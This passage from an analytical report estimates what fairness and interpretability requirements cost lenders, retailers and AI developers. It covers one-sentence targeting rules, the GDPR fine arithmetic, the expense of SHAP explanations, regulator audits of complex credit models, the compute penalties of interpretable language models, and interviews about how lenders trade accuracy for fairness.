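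The remaining 23 cents is also uncertain. The standard errors are 24 cents for the neural network and 27 cents for the sentence, and Zhang reports no statistically significant difference between them. Choosing the neural network as the benchmark because it did best on the test customers also favours it, since the best result in a comparison usually reflects some luck. If the causal forest were the benchmark, using the sentence would have lost no profit.

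The neural network's lead over mailing everyone also looks too large. It mails only about 18% of customers, which saves about 30 cents of postage per customer, but its measured advantage is 61 cents. The remaining 31 cents or so would have to come from not mailing people whose coupons would have reduced profit, for instance because they would have used them on something they were going to buy anyway. But only 3.6% of customers bought anything in December, and by the study's formula, giving all of those buyers $10 off would cost only about 16 cents per customer. Chance therefore probably explains part of the lead.

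The one-sentence policy and the neural network each select about 18% of customers for a mailing, but only a third of the network's selections appear on both lists. Two policies can evidently earn similar amounts by mailing quite different customers, which fits the idea that a simple policy is often among the many good ones.

A retailer probably loses less from limiting a model to one sentence than a lender would, because a wasted coupon costs 37 cents plus perhaps a needless discount, while a bad loan can cancel the profit from several good ones. But a one-sentence limit is about the strictest form of interpretability, and a scorecard would restrict a lender much less.

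#### Why simplifying the complex model works less well

A firm that already has a complex model might simply look for the sentence that imitates it best. Zhang tried this, and the resulting sentence earned $2.59, or 21 cents less than the one learned directly from the data. (Zhang gives its loss against the neural network as 53 cents, but the reported profits imply 44.)

A rule trained to imitate a complex model copies the model's mistakes. Suppose a rule can send coupons to only one of two groups. A coupon earns $3 from each student and $2 from each pensioner, but the complex model wrongly estimates $4 for pensioners. A rule that imitates the model picks the pensioners, while a rule fitted to the sales data would more likely pick the students.

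Zhang also gives a mathematical reason. The direct method chooses the sentence with the highest profit on the training data, so no other sentence of that length can earn more on that data. This guarantee doesn't cover new customers, and it assumes a search through every possible sentence. With very noisy data, a good complex model can even be the better guide, because it has already averaged out some of the noise.

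The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the direct method learned from 80% of the customers, while for the simplified sentence Zhang trained the neural network on 40% and fitted the sentence on another 40%. The 21-cent difference is smaller than the standard error of the direct sentence's profit. Learning directly is the sensible default, but this experiment does not establish how much it gains.

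#### How large a fine would have to be

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about automated decisions. Lawyers disagree on whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Zhang assumes that it does, that only the sentence satisfies it, and that the firm cares only about money. Such a firm complies if

N × c < q × F,

where N is the number of customers, c the profit lost per customer, q the chance of a fine and F its size. With 10 million customers and a loss of 23 cents each, compliance costs $2.3 million. The maximum GDPR fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. Zhang takes $20 million and a 10% chance of paying it, so the expected fine is $2 million and the firm does better by breaking the law. A fine above $23 million or a chance above 11.5% would reverse that.

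This result depends heavily on timing. The $2.3 million is the loss from one month's campaign, and Zhang notes that monthly campaigns would bring the loss to $27.6 million a year. If the 10% chance of a fine also covers a whole year, the fine would have to exceed $276 million, and a $20 million fine would not be enough even if it were certain. The calculation also leaves out any goodwill from customers who understand the policy and the damage from rivals who learn from it. If the true loss is close to zero, which is consistent with the data, almost any fine would be enough.

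### Keeping the complex model and explaining it

A lender that keeps its complex model needs a post-hoc explanation for each refusal. The most common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory to divide a prediction among the applicant's characteristics. It starts from the average prediction, adds the characteristics one at a time, and records how much each changes the prediction. These changes depend on the order in which the characteristics are added, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

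The riskiest borrower in case 2 above has missed payments, uses the card heavily and has a 30% chance of default. The average chance across all four kinds of borrower is 11.5%.

| Order | Missed payments add | Heavy card use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 8.5 points (11.5% → 20%) | 10 points (20% → 30%) |
| Card use first | 14 points (16% → 30%) | 4.5 points (11.5% → 16%) |
| Average | 11.25 points | 7.25 points |

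The lender would list missed payments as the main reason for refusal. But it could also compare this applicant only with approved borrowers who had missed payments too. Those borrowers have a 10% chance of default, and card use accounts for the entire 20-point difference between them and the applicant. The 2026 paper *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives an example of the same effect. Comparing an applicant with approved people who had more similar records of late payment makes use of revolving credit the leading reason, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Both answers are accurate, but a refused applicant receives only one and may act on it.

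SHAP can also be wrong about whether a feature raises or lowers a borrower's risk. For the case 2 borrower who has never missed a payment and uses the card heavily, it attributes 1.75 points of extra risk to card use, but in the model, lighter use would raise that person's risk from 2% to 4%. This happens because heavy use is associated with higher risk on average.

This problem is not limited to SHAP. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) studies explanations that give each variable its own curve. It proves that if the variables are independent, the best explanation of this kind loses exactly the model's interactions, which an additive model would also lose. The lender keeps the accuracy gained from interactions, but the explanation omits them. The result does not hold when variables are related, as they usually are in real data. In tests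 on 13 real datasets, explanations often reproduced more of the model than would be possible if the variables were independent.

Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise, a hybrid model that adds a correction from gradient boosting to a logistic regression. It matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data, with an AUC of 0.776. They also calculated how much of each person's prediction came from the logistic regression. That share was at least 90% for only 6% of card holders and below 70% for 65% of them, so most predictions still relied substantially on the gradient boosting correction, which is hard to interpret.

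The mostly readable predictions were for the riskiest people, 69.5% of whom defaulted. That would suit a lender, which has to give reasons only for refusals. But Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern follows partly from their formula, because a high logistic estimate automatically makes up a larger share of the total. The formula probably also exaggerates their finding that, in East Africa, rural and less educated people received the least readable predictions more often.

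*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) describes how FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools. Seven companies, including Zest AI, H2O.ai and SolasAI, applied their tools to the same credit models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Four companies also built their own models from the same US credit records from 2009 to 2017.

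The researchers asked three questions about each tool:

- *Fidelity*: does it reliably identify the variables that relate to a prediction?
- *Consistency*: do different tools identify the same variables?
- *Usability*: can people act on the results, for example to improve an applicant's chance of approval?

They applied these tests to three legal tasks: giving reasons for refusals, finding and reducing disparate impact, and checking how a model copes with a changing economy. At least some tools produced relevant information for each task, which is evidence against the claim that no complex model can be explained. But tools that agree can still be wrong, since two tools that average over interactions can make the same mistake. A list of the variables behind a disparity is also only a starting point for a search like the Upstart monitor's.

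### When a regulator should allow complex models

Suppose a regulator and a lender want different things from a model. The regulator might want smaller differences between groups, or more caution about a recession. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner and colleagues assume that the regulator can understand only a simple summary of the lender's model, such as how its predictions vary on average with five variables. The regulator has two options:

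1. Ban complex models and set every weight in a simple one.
2. Allow any model, but audit the summary and require it to match set values.

Under an audit, the lender adjusts its predictions to meet the required values and otherwise keeps the model it prefers. Let L be the lender's ideal prediction for an applicant, R the regulator's ideal, and x the few variables in the summary or the simple model. With E for the average over applicants, the audit is better for the regulator if

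min E[(L − R − βx)²] < min E[(R − βx)²],

where each side uses the weights β that make it smallest. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the audit misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's own ideal that a simple model misses. Complex models are therefore worth allowing when the disagreement is easier to describe than a good prediction is.

In Case 1, the lender wants to predict default rates of 5%, 10%, 10% and 40%. The regulator thinks missed payments should add five percentage points less, so it would lower the last two predictions to 5% and 35%. A simple model based only on missed payments would predict 7.5% for people without any and 20% for the rest, with a typical error of about 11 points. Under an audit, the regulator would require predictions for people with missed payments to average 20%. The lender would then lower both predictions in that group by five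 points, which matches the regulator's ideal exactly.

An audit of card use would work less well because the lender could pass it by lowering every prediction by 2.5 points, which would leave the disagreement about missed payments unchanged. Blattner and colleagues prove that the best summary uses the variables that explain the disagreement, which may not be the ones that best predict default. Most explanation tools identify the variables that most affect predictions overall, so a regulator who relied on these tools could audit the wrong variables.

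The researchers tested this on their US credit files, assuming the lender approves anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The approval gap is the difference in approval rates between white applicants and racial or ethnic minority applicants.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no audit | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| XGBoost, audit of 5 variables that predict default | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
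| XGBoost, audit of 5 variables that predict minority status | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Linear model with 5 variables, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Linear model with 5 variables, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

Both audited models had smaller gaps and errors than either simple model. The result held with ten or twenty variables instead of five. Blattner and colleagues conclude that allowing complex models and auditing them can benefit both the lender and the regulator.

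The simple model is a weak baseline, though. A logistic regression on one commercial credit score has an error of 0.1031, the same as XGBoost under the stricter audit. By this measure, the audit erased all the improvement the lender had gained by using 518 variables instead of a score it could buy. That may exaggerate the harm, because the measure penalises deliberate shifts in the predictions even if the ranking of applicants hardly changes. A fairer test would have compared the audited model with a scorecard or additive model that had many variables and its own fairness constraint.

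The stricter audit might also be unlawful in the US. It makes a lender change the weight of certain variables because they reveal who belongs to a minority, and a court could see that as disparate treatment by proxy.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about a severe recession, while the lender weighted the recession at 20% and normal times at 80%. The audit reduced XGBoost's error in the recession from 0.178 to 0.156, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's preferred simple model. The choice of variables to audit made little difference, because those that predict default in normal times also tend to identify the people at risk in a recession.

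Whether the lender prefers the audit depends on what the regulator would do instead. With the lender's own weights, its average error is 0.131 under the audit and 0.142 with the simple model that the regulator prefers. If the regulator only banned complex models and let the lender choose its own simple one, the error would be 0.123, so the lender would prefer the ban to the audit.

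## Computing costs of fairness searches, explanations and interpretable models

Fairness and interpretability requirements also use computing time. Some of this cost arises once, when a firm builds its model, and some recurs with every decision. If a requirement adds R training runs at a price of c each, and adds k to the price of each of N decisions, the extra bill is

R × c + N × k.

Both parts of the computing cost are usually tiny compared with the profit a credit model loses through worse predictions, but they can determine whether anyone could afford to build a large language model.

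### Training runs in a search for a fairer model

Suppose a lender's model has 500 variables. Retraining the model without each variable in turn takes 500 runs, but this tests only single removals. Removing ten variables one at a time, choosing the best removal at each step, takes 500 + 499 + … + 491 = 4,955 runs. Testing every pair takes 124,750 runs. A program like the Upstart monitor's, which picks promising combinations, might train a few thousand candidate models.

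A fairness penalty adds the gap between groups, multiplied by a weight, to the error that training minimises. This would take much less computing if one training run were enough, but nobody knows the right weight beforehand, so the lender may have to train the model several times. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, tried several weights when predicting employees' wages, and of the four they report, only the largest met all ten fairness limits. On 2,102 US small-business loans, slightly raising the weight often made the model predict the same outcome for everyone. A very large weight met the limits but lowered the AUC by about 45%.

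The paper's own method avoids the search for a weight. It adds a final layer that shifts the predictions for a batch of applicants as little as possible until the groups' averages are close enough. Training with this layer gave an AUC 1.46% higher, on average, than making the same correction after training. But the layer has to solve a small optimisation problem for each new batch, which moves some of the computation from training to decision time. It also requires each applicant's group as an input, so a US lender could not use it for race or sex.

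The table shows the cost of these searches if one run takes ten minutes on a 32-core machine that rents for $1.60 an hour (about 27 cents a run), and the lender trains each candidate five times, testing it on a different part of the data each time.

| Search | Candidate models | Training runs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty weight | 1 | 5 | $1.33 |
| Twenty penalty weights | 20 | 100 | $27 |
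| Drop each variable in turn | 500 | 2,500 | $667 |
| Drop ten variables one after another | 4,955 | 24,775 | $6,607 |
| Program-guided search | 5,000 | 25,000 | $6,667 |
| Drop every pair of variables | 124,750 | 623,750 | $166,333 |

The program-guided search would take 174 days on one machine, or under two days on 100 machines. If each machine draws 400 watts, the search uses about 1,700 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a US home uses in two months.

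The ten-minute run is an assumption, because there seem to be no good public measurements of how much time or energy a real lender's search takes, but even a tenfold error would matter little. A lender that earns $20 million a year would spend 0.03% of its profit on the program-guided search. It would lose $720,000 if its profit fell by 3.6%, as the profit of Upstart's partners would have under Model 2. Staff who check and document the candidates probably cost more than the machines. That may also be true at Upstart, which cited operational costs when it limited its newer search to ratios below 0.80.

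Better measurements exist for how fairness methods compare with ordinary training. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) timed several of them:

- Two methods, including one that the paper introduces, needed no additional training and added almost nothing.
- Two had to train a second model, which doubled the training cost.
- Two generated artificial data records, which made the cost dozens of times higher.

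The paper's own low-cost method also did best on fairness, but its developers ran the tests, so the result deserves some caution. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) similarly found that some methods for image models took far more computing without outperforming simpler ones. So a lender with a small budget can reasonably start with the cheaper methods. Samad and colleagues describe their comparison of whole model families as a "lightweight" alternative to searching through the settings of one family. Under the assumptions above, comparing six families would take 30 runs and cost $8.

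### The cost of explaining each refusal

Some fairness methods require extra computing when a model makes decisions. *FairNet* (2025) attaches a small correction module to a trained network and runs it only on some inputs, mostly those from a minority group. On BERT, a language model from 2018, this raised the average computing per input by 3.7%. Inputs from the minority group took about 50% more computing than the others but made up only 7% of all inputs. If they made up 30%, the average increase would be about 15%.

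Post-hoc explanations can cost far more than the decisions they explain. With n variables, the Shapley value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other variables, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the variables in S are known. The earlier example with two variables, missed payments and card use, needed four such averages. Each variable is either in the set or out of it, so n variables have 2ⁿ sets.

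A model made of 1,000 small decision trees might take 20 microseconds to make one prediction on one processor core. An exact explanation can be computed by averaging the model's predictions for every possible set of input variables. Even if each average took only one prediction, this would take 21 seconds for 20 variables, six hours for 30 and about 700 years for 50. With 500 variables there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ sets.

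Sampling avoids most of this work by adding the variables in a limited number of random orders, instead of every possible order, and averaging the results. With 500 variables, each order takes about 500 predictions, so 1,000 orders take about 500,000 predictions, or ten seconds. The result is approximate, and halving the error takes four times as many orders. If a variable's effect typically varies by three percentage points from one order to another, 1,000 orders leave a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Two reasons for refusal whose effects differ by less than that could easily swap places in the ranking.

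For tree models, a faster method called TreeSHAP needs no sampling. It relies on two facts:

1. A model's Shapley values are the sum of the Shapley values of its trees, so the program can handle each tree separately.
2. The path to any leaf of a tree involves only a few variables, and the others have no effect on that leaf.

The work then grows in proportion to the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, that is 1,000 × 64 × 36, or about 2.3 million steps. At 100 million steps a second, one explanation takes 0.023 seconds.

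| Method, 500 variables | Time per refusal | Cost of a million refusals at $0.05 per core-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every set | Impossible | – |
| Sampling, 1,000 orders | 10 seconds | $139 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.023 seconds | $0.32 |

These times are estimates from operation counts, not timings of a real system, which would also spend time loading data and writing the notices. TreeSHAP takes longer if the lender compares each refused applicant with a chosen set of approved borrowers, because the work grows with the size of that set. Still, the computing required is a poor reason for a lender with a tree model to resist explaining its decisions.

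### Searching for a short rule

An additive model needs no separate explanation, so it avoids the computing needed to produce one. A short rule takes even less computing to apply, but finding the best one can take an enormous search.

Suppose the lender turns each of its 500 variables into ten yes-or-no conditions, such as "income below $30,000", for a total of 5,000 conditions. Joining them only with "and" gives 12.5 million rules with two conditions, 21 billion with three and 2.6 × 10¹⁶ with five. A program that checks a million rules a second would take about six hours to check the three-condition rules and over 800 years to check the five-condition rules. Allowing "or" and "not" as well, as Zhang did for the retailer's coupons, adds even more rules.

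Programs that search for optimal rules save time by proving that whole groups of rules cannot beat the best one found so far. In a list of if–then rules, each applicant gets the decision from the first line that fits. Suppose the lender scores a list by its error rate plus one percentage point per line, and the lowest-scoring list so far has three lines and a 10% error rate, for a score of 13. If the first two lines of another list already misjudge 12% of applicants, its score is at least 14, because later lines cannot undo those mistakes. The program can therefore discard every list that starts with those two lines.

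How much computation this saves depends on the data. If one short list is clearly best, the program can rule out most others early, but if thousands score nearly the same, it may have to check many of them. The search may therefore be slow in lending, where many models are about equally accurate, but the lender then loses little accuracy by stopping early. The lender runs the search only when it rebuilds the model.

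### Language models that people can read

Scorecards can't generate text, so researchers have tried to make language models themselves easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report the largest measured computing penalty in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

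The researchers then isolated the part of each model that performed a simple task, such as closing text with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts, called circuits, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable capability.

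Hardware accounts for part of the penalty. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on its matrix units, which multiply solid blocks of numbers, and only about 60 trillion on its other units. When the matrix units process a sparse model, 99.9% of the multiplications involve a zero. The other units can skip the zeros but are 16 times slower. In theory, skipping should be faster once fewer than 6% (60/989) of the weights are non-zero, but Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%.

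Training wastes further computation because the program calculates an update for every weight before selecting which ones to keep, and because it starts with a dense model that it thins out over the first half of training. The researchers think efficiency can be improved considerably, but they do not expect these models ever to match dense ones.

A replication by Jacob Drori, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained about three times as fast. If that gain carried over fully to larger models, the computing penalty would still be about 33 to 330 times. Drori also gives evidence that the method for isolating circuits can produce ones that do not reflect how the model works, in which case the extra computing provides less understanding than it seems to. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction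 of the remaining weights had a meaning of their own, far more than in dense models. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that sparse training still takes substantially more computing than ordinary training.

#### Designs with a smaller penalty

Other designs restrict which parts of the network are active instead of how many connections it has. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active at a time, which pushed each neuron to specialise. Another language model described what each neuron responded to and used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. These predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same error in predicting text, and 50% for guessing.

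These layers had to be eight times as wide to match the dense model. A whole layer, including the attention part, which stays the same size, then needs roughly three to six times as many multiplications as in the dense model. The lower figure assumes software that skips the inactive neurons' outputs.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to removing the penalty. A standard mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each word. All the active experts add their results into the same set of numbers, which makes those numbers hard to interpret. In the new design, each expert's result goes into its own number. The table compares three models that use nearly the same computing per word. Lower loss means better predictions, and a higher readability score means that a description written for one of these numbers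 fits that number better than it fits the others.

| Model | Loss | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |

The more readable model's loss was no higher than the dense model's, but it was 0.2 higher than that of the standard mixture of experts, which a developer could have built instead. At Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, ordinary models' loss fell in proportion to computing to the power −0.06. At that rate, the more readable model would need about four times as much computing to match the standard mixture of experts. This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups used different models and data.

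Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may also be easier to understand than these scores suggest. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that short descriptions can capture what whole experts do, and that this might eventually eliminate the penalty, though it does not claim that each expert has only one function.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from Guide Labs, reports the lowest overhead and the largest model. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, passes its predictions through a module of more than 33,000 labelled concepts and a larger set of unlabelled ones that it learns. The number of parameters in the module grows in proportion to the network's width, while the number in the rest of the model grows with the square of the width times the number of layers. The module's share of the parameters therefore falls from about 89%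 in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B, and Guide Labs projects less than 1% at the size of the largest models.

That share leaves out any loss of capability. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Those models also differed in data and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the module. In smaller experiments with matched models, the company found a small, fixed penalty that did not grow with scale. However, the module made up most of the parameters in the smallest readable models, which put them at a disadvantage and makes the penalty appear to shrink faster than it does.

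Steerling-8B is also readable in a weaker sense than OpenAI's sparse models. The module shows which concepts contributed to a word, but an ordinary, opaque network determines which concepts apply. About 12% of the measured contribution to the model's predictions bypasses the concepts.

No published study appears to compare a readable model with an equally capable ordinary one at the scale of today's best systems. OpenAI's multiple comes from small models, and the 1% figure for the Guide Labs module is its projected size, not a measured loss.

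### The same multiple in dollars

Steerling-8B's main training run used about 161,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is $322,000, not counting later training or the labelling of more than a trillion words and word fragments with concepts. The table applies several multiples to a $322,000 run, the 27-cent credit model and a hypothetical frontier model whose final training run costs $200 million.

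| Computing needed | Credit model | 8-billion-parameter model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $0.27 | $322,000 | $200 million |
| 1.04 times | $0.28 | $335,000 | $208 million |
| 4 times | $1.07 | $1.3 million | $800 million |
| 100 times | $27 | $32 million | $20 billion |
| 1,000 times | $267 | $322 million | $200 billion |

A lender could easily afford a thousandfold increase in computing, because computing is a small part of what a loan costs. A frontier AI developer already spends heavily on computing, and time might limit it more than money. A training run that normally takes 90 days would take about 25 years on the same chips if it needed 100 times as much computing. The developer could instead keep to its budget and accept a much weaker model.

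Costs that recur with every answer widen the difference between lenders and AI developers. Making a million credit decisions takes about 20 seconds on one processor core, and a thousandfold increase in computing time would raise the cost to 28 cents. If an AI developer spends $5 billion a year running its models for users, a 4% overhead adds $200 million a year, and a hundredfold increase would bring the annual total to $500 billion.

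## How lenders decide whether to accept a less accurate model

Searching for a fairer credit model takes little computing, so a lender's main decision is how much accuracy to give up for one. Lenders rarely publish how they decide. The best evidence comes from Black and colleagues' interviews with 35 people who build, test, supply or supervise models at US financial institutions.

### Who took part

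The researchers approached more than 100 practitioners, some directly and others through their networks and referrals, and 35 agreed to take part. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 were vendors or other outside specialists, 7 were lawyers and 7 were regulators. They came from dozens of organisations, and each spoke anonymously for up to an hour.

Interviews like these show which practices exist, but not how common they are. Nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator took part. In-house lawyers had a reason to make their employer's testing sound thorough, and vendors of fairness tests had a reason to make lenders sound reluctant. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finished rewriting its credit regulation in 2026, so they mostly describe lenders that expected federal examiners to ask about disparate impact.

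### From a disparity to a decision

Procedures differ between lenders, but participants described a common sequence:

1. Staff rate each model by how directly it affects customers. Models that approve or price loans get the closest review.
2. They check the input variables for protected characteristics and close proxies. A former regulator had seen lenders keep red, yellow and green lists of variables that are banned, doubtful or safe.
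3. They measure the model's disparities, often with the AIR.
4. If a disparity exceeds the lender's own threshold, they search for an alternative model.
5. A business executive decides whether to use it.
6. Staff write a memo for the regulator that justifies the choice, including why the lender rejected any viable alternative.

Some lenders stop before the search. One lawyer's institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the historical difference between groups. The lender in the earlier worked example would pass this test because its predictions match each group's true repayment rate, even though it approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Another lawyer's firm often did no statistical testing on models built from ordinary credit data, partly because it was unsure what it would change in response to the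 results.

Most participants who described a search said their firms relied on drop-one analysis, a simple method that drops each variable in turn. A few firms train thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest one that is accurate enough.

The compliance team only advises. An engineer explained that an executive can decide the alternative model "is not worth the cost" and accept the legal risk of keeping the original one. One lawyer did not think lenders had to make unprofitable decisions.

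### How much accuracy lenders will give up

Participants described very different limits.

| Loss of performance accepted | Setting | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2% | Firms that choose among thousands of candidates | A vendor and an engineer with regulatory experience |
| None | Several companies' searches | A former regulator |
| None: a KS of 0.49 is too low if the baseline has 0.50 | Some modellers | A vendor |
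| None: a change of 0.000001 in AUC matters | Some modellers | A vendor |

None of these accounts comes from a modeller defending a strict limit, so they may make modellers sound more extreme than they are.

A percentage tolerance is also hard to interpret without knowing the metric, and participants' firms used AUC, KS, accuracy or forecast losses in dollars. A 2% cut lowers an AUC of 0.75 to 0.735, which removes 6% of the model's advantage over guessing, because guessing scores 0.5. The same cut lowers a KS of 0.50 to 0.49, which removes only 2% of the advantage, because guessing scores zero. The modellers who refused a KS of 0.49 rejected a loss that a 2% tolerance would allow.

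The claim about an AUC change of 0.000001 is unreasonable if the vendor reported it accurately. On a test set of 10,000 repayers and 1,000 defaulters, that change means ten of the ten million repayer-defaulter pairs swapped order, far too few to distinguish from chance.

Zero tolerance is hard to defend even when the measured difference is larger. Suppose modellers train 100 equally accurate candidates, and chance alone makes their measured AUCs vary with a standard deviation of 0.002. The highest will typically be about 0.005 above the average. A lender that uses the top-scoring model as its baseline and accepts no loss of accuracy would reject the other 99, including any that are fairer, because of a difference due to chance. Retesting the baseline and the alternatives on fresh data would remove most of this advantage.

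A lender with zero tolerance for lost accuracy gives up no measured accuracy for fairness, however large the losses in experiments. If such lenders are common, US lenders have avoided many of the losses estimated in earlier sections by rejecting the less accurate models.

Lenders nearly always decide case by case how much accuracy they will give up. Staff responsible for a model's performance argue over it with fair lending staff, and one vendor called the question "the source of half of my misery in life". Several participants wanted regulators to set a numerical limit, which might also have resolved the impasse between Upstart and its monitor.

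### Larger losses from ageing models

Credit models usually become less accurate as the economy and the mix of applicants change. Two vendors complained that lenders accept a larger loss of accuracy from these changes (2.5% or 5%, in one vendor's example) than they would accept to reduce a disparity. Their complaint is similar to the dispute over Upstart's model.

A lender puts up with an ageing model because replacing it costs money, whereas rejecting a fairer alternative carries only legal risk. A fairer model that starts 3% behind will also age, so the losses can add up.

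The complaint still has force, because a lender that lets a model's performance decline with age before rebuilding it has put an upper limit on what the lost accuracy is worth. Suppose a rebuild costs $500,000, and the lender waits until performance has fallen by 5%. It evidently thinks that smaller losses cost it less than $500,000 over the life of a new model. An executive who rejects a fairer model because of a 2% loss should then be able to explain why that loss would cost more than a rebuild. The loss still has a cost, but the two teams have a dollar figure to argue about.

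### Examinations, lawsuits and goodwill

Participants said federal examinations had driven their work more than lawsuits had. A lawyer said colleagues searched for alternatives and documented the search mostly to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam". The lawyer added that without the legal risk, the institution would not review its models for disparate impact at all.

A refused applicant can't see the lender's model or how it treated other applicants, so a neutral-looking rule with unequal effects may never prompt a complaint or lawsuit. Examiners can ask for the search records without waiting for a complaint, and can tell a lender to fix a problem before starting formal enforcement.

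A smaller penalty can matter more than a larger one if it is more likely. In an invented example, a fairer model would cost a lender $400,000 a year, which is 2% of its $20 million profit. If a lawsuit over the original model would cost $10 million but has only a 1% chance of succeeding each year, the expected penalty is $100,000, and the lender keeps the original model. If examiners have a 30% chance of objecting to the original model, and dealing with their objections would cost $2 million, the expected penalty is $600,000, and the fairer model is cheaper.

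Lawsuits and settlements still have some effect. One lawyer recalled that the fair lending team would cite each new settlement to argue for higher standards. The same lawyer also appealed to colleagues' consciences by asking whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the firm was doing. But few participants thought goodwill was enough. A vendor who worked with insurers, which did not have to test for bias, saw no regular testing among them. A lawyer pointed out that testing without a legal duty can increase a firm's risk, presumably because the results could be used as evidence against it.

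People who prepare for examinations may overrate how much examinations matter, and the study has no comparison group of similar lenders without examiners. However, the accounts from lawyers, engineers and vendors are consistent with one another.

Examinations also influenced what lenders chose not to do. An engineer said that testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law protects other characteristics. Another engineer, who had regulatory experience, said that many institutions wanted to show the regulator "a credible performance" of a search for a better model, which is different from wanting to find one. Vague expectations made this easier, but they also left room for a few firms to try more ambitious methods.

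### Two teams for one model

Many lenders separate the people who build models from those who test them for bias. Only the testers can see estimates of applicants' race, which reduces the risk that a modeller will use race as an input and commit disparate treatment. At some lenders, modellers can't see the test results either. One engineer said that testers would tell modellers to change a model without showing them the analysis, so the two teams had to find a fix by trial and error.

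One vendor said this arrangement requires "two complete new model teams". If the second team has four people who each cost $200,000 a year, it adds $800,000 a year, or 120 times the $6,667 computing bill estimated earlier for a program-guided search.

The separation probably also increases the accuracy lost. Testers who receive a finished model tend to look for small changes, such as dropping a variable. A modeller who knew about the disparity earlier could look for better data or try a different kind of model, and might reduce the disparity with less loss of accuracy. A lender that considers only the testers' options and finds them all too inaccurate may wrongly conclude that no good alternative exists.

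Some lenders have found compromises. One lets modellers run an automatic bias estimator that reports disparities without revealing anyone's race. The lender limits the number of runs, because a modeller who ran the estimator 150 times could gradually work out the demographic information. Other lenders let a single team build the most accurate model, record it, and only then test for disparities.

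Fear of disparate treatment claims also keeps many lenders from using methods that consider race or sex during training. One engineer, whose firm used such a method that trains networks against each other, found it much more effective than dropping variables. Another engineer's lawyers approved a search that used demographic data only to compare models after training. The accuracy that a typical lender loses may therefore be partly due to an outdated way of searching for fairer models.

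### Do the rules deter better models?

Fair lending rules could also discourage lenders from building better models, a loss that no lender measures. In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue that regulators and courts have focused almost entirely on equal outcomes, such as equal approval rates, and neglected *validity*, meaning how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. They say this focus has stifled useful innovation in machine learning and new kinds of data.

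A lender worried about its adverse impact ratio (AIR) might never buy data that would make its predictions for a group more accurate. In the worked example, group B's middle band contains 20 people with a 0.85 chance of repaying, and the lender approves them all. Suppose it buys new data and learns that ten of them have a 0.95 chance and the other ten have a 0.75 chance. It would then refuse the second ten, which would raise its profit from €775 to €800. Fewer people in B would take on loans they can't repay, but the AIR would fall from 0.625 to 0.50.

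Most of the experiments described earlier would miss the €25 the lender forgoes, because they compare constrained and unconstrained models built from the same data and so can't measure the effect of data that a lender avoided collecting. Caro and colleagues want regulators to weigh equal validity alongside equal outcomes. Otherwise, they warn, a lender could equalise approvals by accepting people from a protected group at random, which would harm those who default. They do not conclude that disparate impact law should be abolished.

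The CFPB made a broader version of the deterrence argument in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule that removed disparate impact from its credit regulation. The agency worried that uncertainty about effects on protected groups could deter lenders from adopting innovative or cheaper practices, and it expected the change to encourage new modelling techniques and data sources. It did not estimate how much innovation the old regulation had prevented.

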